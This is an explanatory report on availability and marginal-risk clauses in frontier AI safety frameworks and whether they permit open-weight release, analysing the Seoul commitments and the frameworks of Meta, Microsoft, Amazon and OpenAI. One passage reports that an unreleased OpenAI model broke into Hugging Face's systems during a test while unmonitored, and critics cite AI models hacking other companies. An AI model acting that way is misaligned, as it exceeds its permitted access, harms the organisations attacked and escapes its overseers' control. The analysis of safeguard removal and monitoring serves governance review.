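# Marginal-Risk and Availability Clauses in AI Safety Frameworks, and Whether They Permit Open-Weight Release

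## The Seoul commitments, open weights, and absolute and marginal risk

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers each company watches for, how dangerous a model may become, and what the company will do when a model reaches that point. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that the developer names in advance a level of capability that stands in for unacceptable risk. When a model reaches that level, the developer adds safeguards or, if these look insufficient, stops scaling and deploying the model.

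Several frameworks also contain an availability clause, under which the developer judges its model's risk or safeguards against what is already available elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. Such a clause matters to a company considering an open-weight release, in which it publishes a model's trained parameters (its weights) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. If a rival has already published an equivalent model, the company can argue that its own release changes very little. Whether the argument succeeds depends in part on what the company promised beforehand, and most large developers made that promise in Seoul.

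### What the signatories promised

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which met in Paris in February 2025. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, two of which are the most relevant here.

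In paragraph II, the signatories commit to setting thresholds at which "severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "deemed intolerable" unless the developer adequately mitigates them. They also commit to checking whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to crossing one. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk.

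In Paragraph IV, signatories promise explicit processes for handling a model that meets or exceeds a threshold. They will continue developing and deploying it only if they themselves assess that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The word "residual" has a settled meaning in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that inherent risk is the level before any mitigation and residual risk is the level that remains afterwards. Paragraph IV therefore compares the risk that remains after safeguards with a threshold the company has already set. None of the eight paragraphs mentions competitors' models or existing tools, but developers and critics disagree about whether "intolerable" can still have a comparative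 meaning.

The scope of the Seoul commitments also affects open-weight releases. They apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This includes a model that only equals the best existing one, but not a model that trails the best by enough, whatever it can do. The threshold also rises each time somebody releases a stronger model. This leaves a gap for open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that open-weight models are consistently 6 to 12 months behind the proprietary frontier. A signatory could argue that a release with that sort of lag was never "frontier AI", and the text doesn't specify how far behind a model must be to fall outside the definition.

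The text also gives companies wide latitude in defining thresholds. They may use model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". Publishing weights is a deployment context, so a company may draw a stricter line for open release than for access through its own servers. The last phrase is loose enough that a company might also try to count the availability of similar models as a risk factor. The one condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and frameworks can fall well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 16 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, and notes that OpenAI only implies which outcomes are unacceptable and would have to state the maximum risk it accepts.

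Finally, the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. Adding an availability clause to a later version of a framework therefore does not in itself break the Seoul commitments. The company must explain the change, however, and developers often fail to do so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. Under a strict standard, which requires the account to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change, 64 per cent of material changes went unannounced. Under a lenient standard, 30 per cent did. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment.

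An AI system did the first pass of that coding, and no human coded the material independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The gap between the two standards also shows how much depends on what counts as an explanation. A company can give honest reasons for a revision, as the Seoul text asks, without listing what it changed. Someone checking a framework should compare the full text of successive versions and use the changelog only as a guide.

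### Who signed

The British government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (including Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records no later additions, and the nonprofit evaluator METR gave the same total in December 2025, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

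METR counted twelve signatories with published frameworks in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The thirteenth framework in the count by Williams and colleagues belongs to Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a signatory. The six had no published availability clauses at that point, and some of them favour open release. MLex, for example, describes 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models.

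Some developers whose models a signatory might cite as "equivalent" never signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek instead joined sixteen other Chinese companies in a domestic pledge in December 2024, which uses language similar to Seoul's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2 was among the leading open-weight models of mid-2025, is also not one of the twenty Seoul signatories. A signatory that invokes an availability clause may therefore be comparing itself with a company that made no Seoul commitment to set a threshold for intolerable risk.

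Later voluntary pledges have not changed the Seoul text. In February 2026 the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune (2026) describes as a separate set of voluntary agreements. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that they cover multilingual evaluation and research on real-world use. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, all Seoul signatories, signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

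### Why open weights are a special case

A company that offers hosted access keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The company can see and refuse requests, close accounts, fix failed safeguards and, as a last resort, switch the model off.

A developer gives up these controls when it releases a model's weights. Once people have copied the files, nobody can recall them, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the "irreversibility dilemma". Anyone who has the files can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and can run it without the filters a hosted service would apply. The model runs on the user's machines, so the developer has no record of what people ask it and no account to suspend.

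Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments calls on signatories to consider how well their mitigations work against foreseeable use and misuse, and paragraph III gives modifying the system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased weights as examples of mitigations. Once the weights are published, they can no longer be secured, and the modified behaviour lasts only as long as users leave it alone, so an estimate of residual risk for an open release must treat most safeguards as removable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* acknowledges that it is still unclear how far any of them will survive tampering. The same model could therefore fall below an intolerable-risk threshold as a hosted service and above it as a download.

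The commitments contain no rule specific to open release, and they mention weights only in passages about protecting unreleased ones. They do not define "deploy", though the natural reading includes publication, since otherwise a company could avoid paragraph IV by giving the model away. The signatories evidently saw no conflict in principle between the commitments and open release. In the government's announcement, the Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive restated the institute's commitment to open-source its language models, and Meta's Nick Clegg pointed to the open release of Llama 3.

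Although open models generally lag behind closed ones, they can nearly match them on a particular dangerous task. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for resistance to tampering before it published the weights in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, and that the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. Such results make an availability clause matter in practice, because a company that wants to publish weights can point to comparable models that people have already downloaded.

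### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk in a world with the model and the risk in a stated baseline without it. The baseline is the set of tools, information or models against which the developer compares the new one. As arithmetic:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

Suppose a town has nine fireworks shops and an average of 20 fireworks fires a year. A tenth shop opens, raising the absolute risk to 20.5 expected fires a year, so the tenth shop's marginal risk is half a fire. A council that judges each applicant by the risk it adds has little reason to refuse the tenth shop. If the council had instead decided years ago that more than 15 fires a year was intolerable, the town would already be over the limit before the tenth owner applied, though he could truthfully say that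 refusing him would hardly help. If the town had only two fireworks fires a year before any shop opened, the ten shops together account for 18.5. The tenth shop's marginal risk is half a fire only when the other nine are counted as part of the background.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk as an amount of harm and never as a percentage of the baseline, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It recommends using marginal rather than absolute risk in most cases where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. But it warns that if companies included the risk they expect from competitors' future systems in the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

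Developers have a practical reason to prefer the marginal measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, and Williams and colleagues point out that there is too little evidence to put a firm number on their absolute probability. A comparison is easier because researchers can run an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful over a baseline. In studies of weapons and cyber risks, the baseline is typically internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The industry also uses a marginal measure to explain the purpose of safety frameworks. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, considers them especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing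 tools".

None of this commits a developer to using a competitor's model as the baseline. Human performance, an earlier state of the world and the company's own previous model are also used. Williams and colleagues regard the competitor baseline as unusual by the standards of other industries. European transport regulation has a comparative principle, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, but Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they offer is biosecurity, where people sometimes reason that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already do. Unlike AI developers, those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

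*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the marginal-risk argument that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, and it proposes lighter measures for models well below the frontier. It still asks for standardised evaluation of open models that match the best closed ones, and it cautions that a comparison at release does not settle how much downstream harm may follow.

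### The questions a reviewer must answer

Someone deciding whether an availability clause lets a company publish a model's weights can answer the following questions in order. An early answer may make the later questions unnecessary. For example, if the clause does not cover open release, the rival's model is irrelevant.

1. What does the clause permit? In some frameworks the comparison is part of the threshold itself, so that a model with available equivalents may never cross it (a comparative threshold). In others the developer may lower its safeguards after a model crosses the threshold, because a rival's safeguards are weaker (an adjustment clause).
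2. What is the baseline, and does it include other AI models, and from what date?
3. Is an equivalent model already public, in the sense that people can download its weights and that it performs as well on the dangerous tasks in question?
4. Does another open model add risk even so, for example by reaching more users or by being easier to alter?
5. Does the company's intolerable-risk threshold still bind, even if the marginal risk is small?
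6. What does the law require, now that the European Union and California attach legal duties to safety frameworks?

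## Frameworks that measure danger against what is already available

The table below sorts the twenty Seoul signatories by whether their frameworks contain a comparative threshold, an adjustment clause or neither. Some signatories have no framework.

| Type of clause | Signatory | What the company compares | Text behind the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative threshold | Amazon | Uplift beyond public research and existing tools | First version, February 2025 |
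| Comparative threshold | Microsoft | Uplift beyond available tools and information, including open-weight models | First version, February 2025 |
| Comparative threshold, in one part of the critical level only | Meta | Whether deploying the model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Version 2, April 2026 |
| Adjustment clause | Anthropic | Other developers' safeguards | Version 2.2, May 2025 (version 3.4 has replaced it) |
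| Adjustment clause | Google | Security of similar public models | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Adjustment clause | OpenAI | Other developers' safeguards | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Neither found | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | – | Versions current in late 2025 |
| No framework found | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | – | Position in December 2025 |
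| No framework for frontier models found | IBM (summary of governance practices), Samsung (framework for on-device AI) | – | Position in December 2025 |

The table starts from the October 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, which found comparisons with competitors in six frameworks. These belong to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they divide evenly between the two kinds of clause. At least two of these companies have since changed their texts. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, and Anthropic's policy has moved from version 2.2 to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The other entries follow the 2025 texts. METR recorded no revision of Microsoft's or Amazon's framework up to December 2025, but newer versions may exist.

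The survey's count of six is a minimum, so the frameworks in the "neither" row need a closer look. By METR's count, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, so they have nowhere to build in a comparison with what is already available. G42, Magic and xAI do have thresholds. G42 would act once a model could help someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, and a rival's release doesn't change whether a model can do that. Magic's threshold is expert-level guidance that "increases the accessibility or severity of bioweapon development". Magic doesn't say what the increase is measured from, so it could argue that its model increases nothing if people can already get the same guidance from another model. xAI and Magic also rely heavily on benchmark scores, which don't change when a rival releases a model.

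In December 2025, Mistral AI had signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework, so it had no published threshold for a release to breach. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Mistral has since released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model for the open-weight market. Unless Mistral has published a framework in the meantime, a reviewer can judge that release only against the Seoul commitments and the law.

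### Meta's 2025 framework and "uniquely enable"

Meta (2025) began its first framework with the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as low-skilled groups obtaining known chemical or biological weapons, or an AI system breaking into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios that might be enough to produce it, then rated a model by how much it would contribute to those scenarios. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this an outcome-based threshold, in which the developer defines an intolerable outcome and tests whether a model could "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to it. The model's rating can depend on what else is already available, even though the intolerable outcome stays fixed.

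Meta's framework had three risk levels. A model was critical if it would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing such a model. A model was high risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out, and Meta would not release it unless mitigations reduced the risk. A model that gave no significant uplift was moderate risk, and Meta could release it.

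Meta's framework could give a model a lower risk rating if a rival had already published the weights of a model equally capable on the dangerous tasks. The glossary limited the critical level to cases where the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta's model would not meet that test, because someone could attempt the scenario with the rival's model. For the high level, Meta had to find significant uplift. The glossary described uplift studies that compare people using the new model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the control group had the rival's model, the two groups should do about equally well, so the study would find little uplift. Meta's model would then be rated moderate, although its capabilities had not changed.

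The definitions also left a gap between the high and critical levels. The high level was for a model that "does not enable execution of any threat scenario". If a model could enable a scenario but a rival's model could too, it was too capable for the high level and not unique enough for the critical one. A reviewer could sensibly have treated it as high anyway. But Meta set no fixed measure of uplift that it could be held to, because it considered the science too weak for definitive numbers and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers.

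Meta's framework considered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could already bring about at the same scale or cost with existing tools and resources. A rival's open model is an existing tool, so its release could take an outcome outside the framework. The glossary's definition of frontier AI had a similar effect, because it covered only models that exceed the most advanced ones and so excluded a model that equalled a rival's. The framework's introduction also included models that match the most advanced ones.

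Meta committed to weighing benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical level. This fits awkwardly with its rule against releasing models at the high level, so benefits would have mattered mainly for moderate models. Meta gave no formula for weighing them. It accepted that estimating benefits involves subjective judgement, and cited access to advanced models for scientific research as a benefit that is clear but extremely difficult to quantify. The 2025 text therefore left the decision to openly release a model with a published equivalent largely to Meta's discretion. Williams and colleagues point out that if the benefits persuade Meta to accept weaker safeguards, developers who compare themselves with Meta may lower their own.

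The Center for AI Policy argued in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that Meta had used "uniquely" to narrow its thresholds and that the word's meaning was unclear. Williams and colleagues also found it unclear how Meta applied the test. Meta explained that having a dangerous capability doesn't show that a model would enable harm, and that it wanted to avoid holding back models that pose no catastrophic risk. That is a good reason to compare a model with a search engine or a textbook, but a weaker reason to compare it with another AI model of the same kind. If two companies publish equivalent models, each can truthfully claim that a catastrophic scenario would occur without its own model, even if the scenario would be impossible without at least one of them.

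### What Meta kept in 2026

In April 2026, Meta replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps "uniquely enable" in only one part of the critical level. The new framework's main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being a material factor in the outcome. A material factor can be replaceable, just as a getaway driver is a material factor in a robbery even if the gang could easily have hired someone else.

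| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
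| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift. Release. | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |
| "Uniquely enabling" | An essential controlling factor, without which the scenario would not occur | An essential controlling factor |
| "Net new" outcome | Impossible with existing tools and resources | Impossible with existing tools and resources if people have no general-purpose AI |
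| Control group in uplift studies | Has existing AI models | Has existing AI models |

If a rival has published an equivalent model, Meta can still argue that its own doesn't uniquely enable anything. But that argument now removes only one of the two grounds for a critical rating, and it is no longer enough for a moderate rating. The model is still rated high if deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario, and Meta may then deploy it only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

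The new scope also makes a rival's release less relevant. Meta now judges whether an outcome is "net new" against a world without general-purpose AI, so a rival's open model can't stop an outcome from qualifying. A model now counts as frontier AI if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's own existing models in one of the risk areas, or if it took at least 10^26 computing operations to train.

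Some of Meta's tests also have fixed thresholds, which a rival's release does not affect. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. If the model succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time in any category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete.

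The comparison with available models could still return through uplift studies, because Meta did not change its definition of such a study, which lets the control group use existing AI models. If Meta relied on one to decide whether a model substantially contributes to a scenario, a rival's open model could again make the contribution look negligible. Several of the cyber scenarios also involve attacks at much lower cost than is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". The more natural reading of that phrase is a world without advanced AI, but Meta's glossary defines Frontier AI as models that Meta itself is developing, which would keep the rival's model in the comparison. A reviewer should ask which reading Meta used.

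Meta's change log lists the new main standard but omits two edits that make the framework less comparative, the deletion of the sentence about "this particular model" and the change to the net-new test. Like the unannounced changes that Zhu traced, these can be found only by comparing the two versions. The revision also loosened some requirements. "Stop" became "develop with mitigations" at the critical level, and "do not release" became "deploy with mitigations" at the high level. The second change is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 text already instructed Meta to reduce a high-level model's risk to moderate.

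Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) applies the new standards to open, API and closed deployments, but they are harder to satisfy for an open release. Before publishing weights, Meta commits to train the model further on the dangerous subjects, estimate the most it could do, and consider adversaries who can change its behaviour through continued training. A model rated high risk before safeguards can therefore be released as open weights only if the safeguards survive that kind of retraining. The document drops the 2025 promise to weigh benefits below the critical level, but keeps a general section on benefits. For models rated moderate risk, Meta may still consider factors outside the framework.

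### How Meta has applied the new framework

Meta first used the new framework for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out a material contribution to its threat scenarios. Meta also tested three unnamed open models on bottlenecks an attacker would face in making a working weapon. The best open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, compared with 50.0 for Muse Spark, and both scored 92.0 on operational execution. Muse Spark scored higher on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3.

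If Meta had treated available models as its baseline, the biological and operational scores would have given it grounds for a lower rating, but it kept the high rating. This is only modest evidence of how Meta reads the new test, because Muse Spark's lead on chemical threats might have justified the rating by itself, and Meta was planning a hosted service, where it could add safeguards anyway.

Open-weight releases were a harder case. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. Its model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. On 15 October Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* reported that this version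 had extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when run without outside guardrails.

The measures that brought the hosted Muse Spark down to moderate in April included refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of possible attackers. Detection and monitoring are not available for an open version. The framework requires Meta to update a model's preparedness report if moving from closed deployment to open release materially changes the earlier risk assessment. A reviewer should check in that report whether Meta's rating of the open version rests on the extra training, on lower measured capability or on the existence of similar open models. The framework gives a clear basis for the first two but not for the third.

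Meta has also become more selective in its public case for openness. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* quotes the company as writing in February 2025 that "open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential", because sharing research encourages innovation and lets organisations learn from one another's assessments. In the framework it published that month, Meta argued that outside experts can assess an open model independently, which helps everyone evaluate risk better. It also said it intended to keep releasing models openly, a sentence missing from the 2026 version. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reported that by July 2025 Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was citing safety concerns and promising to be "rigorous" about what the company opened.

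Zuckerberg returned to the subject in an essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, where he complained of American restrictions that benefit foreign labs (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). This resembles an availability argument, since restricting American models achieves less if people can download foreign ones. But Meta's thresholds don't mention the nationality of the alternatives, so the argument could count only as a benefit. SiliconANGLE reported from the same essay that Meta's board was adopting a structure for setting its own AI safety criteria, which may eventually affect how Meta applies the framework.

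Critics told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Zuckerberg was not fully reckoning with the risks of rapid development. One critic, Anthony Aguirre, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. In October, Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie. This practice makes it easier to argue from availability, because a model that trails the frontier is more likely to have published equivalents.

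### Microsoft and Amazon

After testing a model's capabilities, Microsoft makes a wider assessment that also considers the model's uplift over "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models", as quoted by Williams and colleagues. This assessment helps Microsoft rate a dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and the rating informs its decisions about mitigations and deployment.

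Microsoft's high level for weapons, as quoted by METR, includes meaningful uplift to someone with a science education seeking to develop and deliver a known weapon. If a rival's open model already gives that person the same help, Microsoft could find the additional uplift small and choose a lower rating, but it doesn't have to. Available open models are one consideration alongside test results, possible safeguards, and social and institutional factors, and the quoted text gives no rule for how much each should count. The low level also depends on what is already available, because it includes a model that responds only with information that is already public. A company could argue that an answer anyone can get from a downloaded model is already public, although that stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

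Microsoft therefore has discretion both in rating a model and in deciding what the rating means for deployment. METR lists Microsoft among the developers with conditions for halting deployment, but a lower rating makes a model less likely to meet those conditions.

Amazon's wording is shorter and includes fewer factors to weigh. Its thresholds for weapons and for offensive cyber operations depend on material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues quote no such comparison from Amazon's third threshold, for automated AI research, so a rival's release may not affect whether a model crosses it. When a model crosses a threshold, Amazon's developers are to apply appropriate safeguards.

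For weapons and cyber operations, the result depends on whether a rival's model counts as an existing tool. Williams and colleagues think it might. The ordinary meaning of "tool" supports this reading and would cover hosted models as well as downloadable ones. However, Amazon's only example is internet search, which could suggest that it had something narrower in mind. If the rival's model counts, a new model that only equals it gives no excess uplift and stays below the threshold, so that rule neither requires Amazon to add safeguards nor prevents open release. If only search and published research count, Amazon must judge its model as if the rival's did not exist.

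A company can rely on either of these comparative thresholds without telling anyone. OpenAI promises to acknowledge publicly any use of its adjustment clause, but the Microsoft and Amazon passages that Williams and colleagues quote contain no such promise. If a model never crosses a threshold, the company has nothing to announce. To learn whether a rival's model affected the result, a reviewer should ask which AI systems the comparison group could use in the uplift tests.

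## Frameworks that allow weaker safeguards after a rival's release

Adjustment clauses apply only after a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI and Google adopted theirs in 2025, and Anthropic had one until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Only Google's clause mentions open-weight release.

### The conditions in OpenAI's section 4.3

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could open a new kind of route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI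 promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

A rival's release has little effect on whether a model crosses these thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so the comparison excludes a rival's recent model. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. The company could argue that a rival's model had already removed them, but OpenAI's examples describe only what the model itself can do. Competitors' releases matter at the next stage, under section 4.3, "Marginal risk", which OpenAI added in version 2.

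The section applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", so a rival's open model that is dangerous only in cybersecurity is not grounds for OpenAI to relax its biological safeguards.

Version 2 describes the safeguards for High models in an appendix, but it has no such standard for Critical models, and under it OpenAI must halt further development until it has written one. OpenAI therefore had no standard to compare a rival's safeguards with, and an adjustment would have meant relaxing the halt. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already done so. The wording allows that, but only if OpenAI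 meets the section's other conditions.

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. The framework gives no method or standard of proof, and does not require anyone outside the company to check. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

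The difficulty of the confirmation depends on what the rival released. Anyone can download an open-weight model, measure its capabilities and test how easily its refusals can be removed. With a hosted model, outsiders can test the answers but usually can't see the monitoring behind them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's proposal for common safety standards, the company cited its pause in training as a choice it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If OpenAI doesn't know that, it can't rigorously confirm that a closed rival's safeguards are weaker. Section 4.3 is therefore easiest to invoke when the rival's model is open-weight.

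Companies can also misjudge capability, even in their own models. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A company can also overestimate a rival's model and wrongly treat it as High, which would make an adjustment look justified.

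The next condition is that lower safeguards must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is a marginal test because it takes the rival's model as given and compares the risk if OpenAI keeps its usual safeguards with the risk if it lowers them. The framework sets no figure for a meaningful increase. If the rival's model is open and as capable as OpenAI's, OpenAI can argue that anyone who wants the dangerous help can already get it. The condition is much harder for an open-weight release to meet if the rival's model is hosted, because the rival can still withdraw its model or fix the safeguards, while OpenAI could never take back published weights.

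OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment, but it doesn't promise to do so before release or to publish the assessment behind the decision. Elsewhere in the framework, it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise that reasoning to protect safety or intellectual property.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's and release information to support its claim that they are. OpenAI says this is to avoid a race to the bottom. It doesn't say who will receive the information or how much more protective its safeguards must be, so a small difference might be enough. If several rivals have released High models, OpenAI could also compare itself with the least careful one.

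A rival's release could also lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without using section 4.3. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient in the first place. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which the group judges from other companies' models above the thresholds and from public evidence of their safeguards. The group could therefore find modest safeguards sufficient because a rival's are worse. OpenAI would not have adjusted its requirements under section 4.3, so its promises to announce the change and stay more protective would arguably not apply. The framework doesn't explain how the two sections fit together. A reviewer should ask whether a rival's model affected the decision under either section.

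### Can a second open release be more protective?

OpenAI's framework lists three kinds of safeguard against malicious users. Robustness means the model withholds dangerous help even when people try to trick it. Usage monitoring catches misuse before it does unacceptable harm. Trust-based access limits the model to people who are unlikely to misuse it. When OpenAI publishes a model's weights, it gives up monitoring and trust-based access, leaving only robustness.

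Publishing the weights also makes it pointless to protect them from theft, which is one purpose of the strong security controls required for High models in all three areas. For AI that speeds up AI research, those controls are the only safeguard the framework lists at the High level. If a rival had published the weights of such a model and OpenAI then did the same, neither company's weights would be protected, so OpenAI could not claim to be more protective on the only safeguard required.

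For biological, chemical and cyber risks, OpenAI's permission to weaken safeguards depends on how the rival released its model and on whether OpenAI plans to host its own model or publish the weights.

| What the rival released | OpenAI hosts its model | OpenAI publishes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model with weak safeguards | More protective if OpenAI's refusals and monitoring are stronger | Very unlikely to be more protective, because the rival can still monitor users and withdraw the model |
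| Open weights protected only by refusals | More protective | More protective only if OpenAI's safeguards are harder to remove |
| Open weights with safeguards built to resist alteration | More protective | More protective only if OpenAI's safeguards last longer than the rival's |

If both models are open, OpenAI could compare them as released or after a determined user has modified them. In the first comparison, OpenAI's model might look more protective because it refuses more dangerous requests, but this would mean little, since users can train the refusals away. The second comparison fits the rest of the framework better. OpenAI describes robustness as malicious users being unable to elicit the dangerous capability, and it tells its testers to approximate what an adversary could extract, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". A reviewer should accept a claim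 that OpenAI's model is more protective only if OpenAI has tested both models this way.

Developers have two main ways to build protection into a model's weights. They can train a finished model to resist later changes, which is called tamper resistance, or they can filter texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

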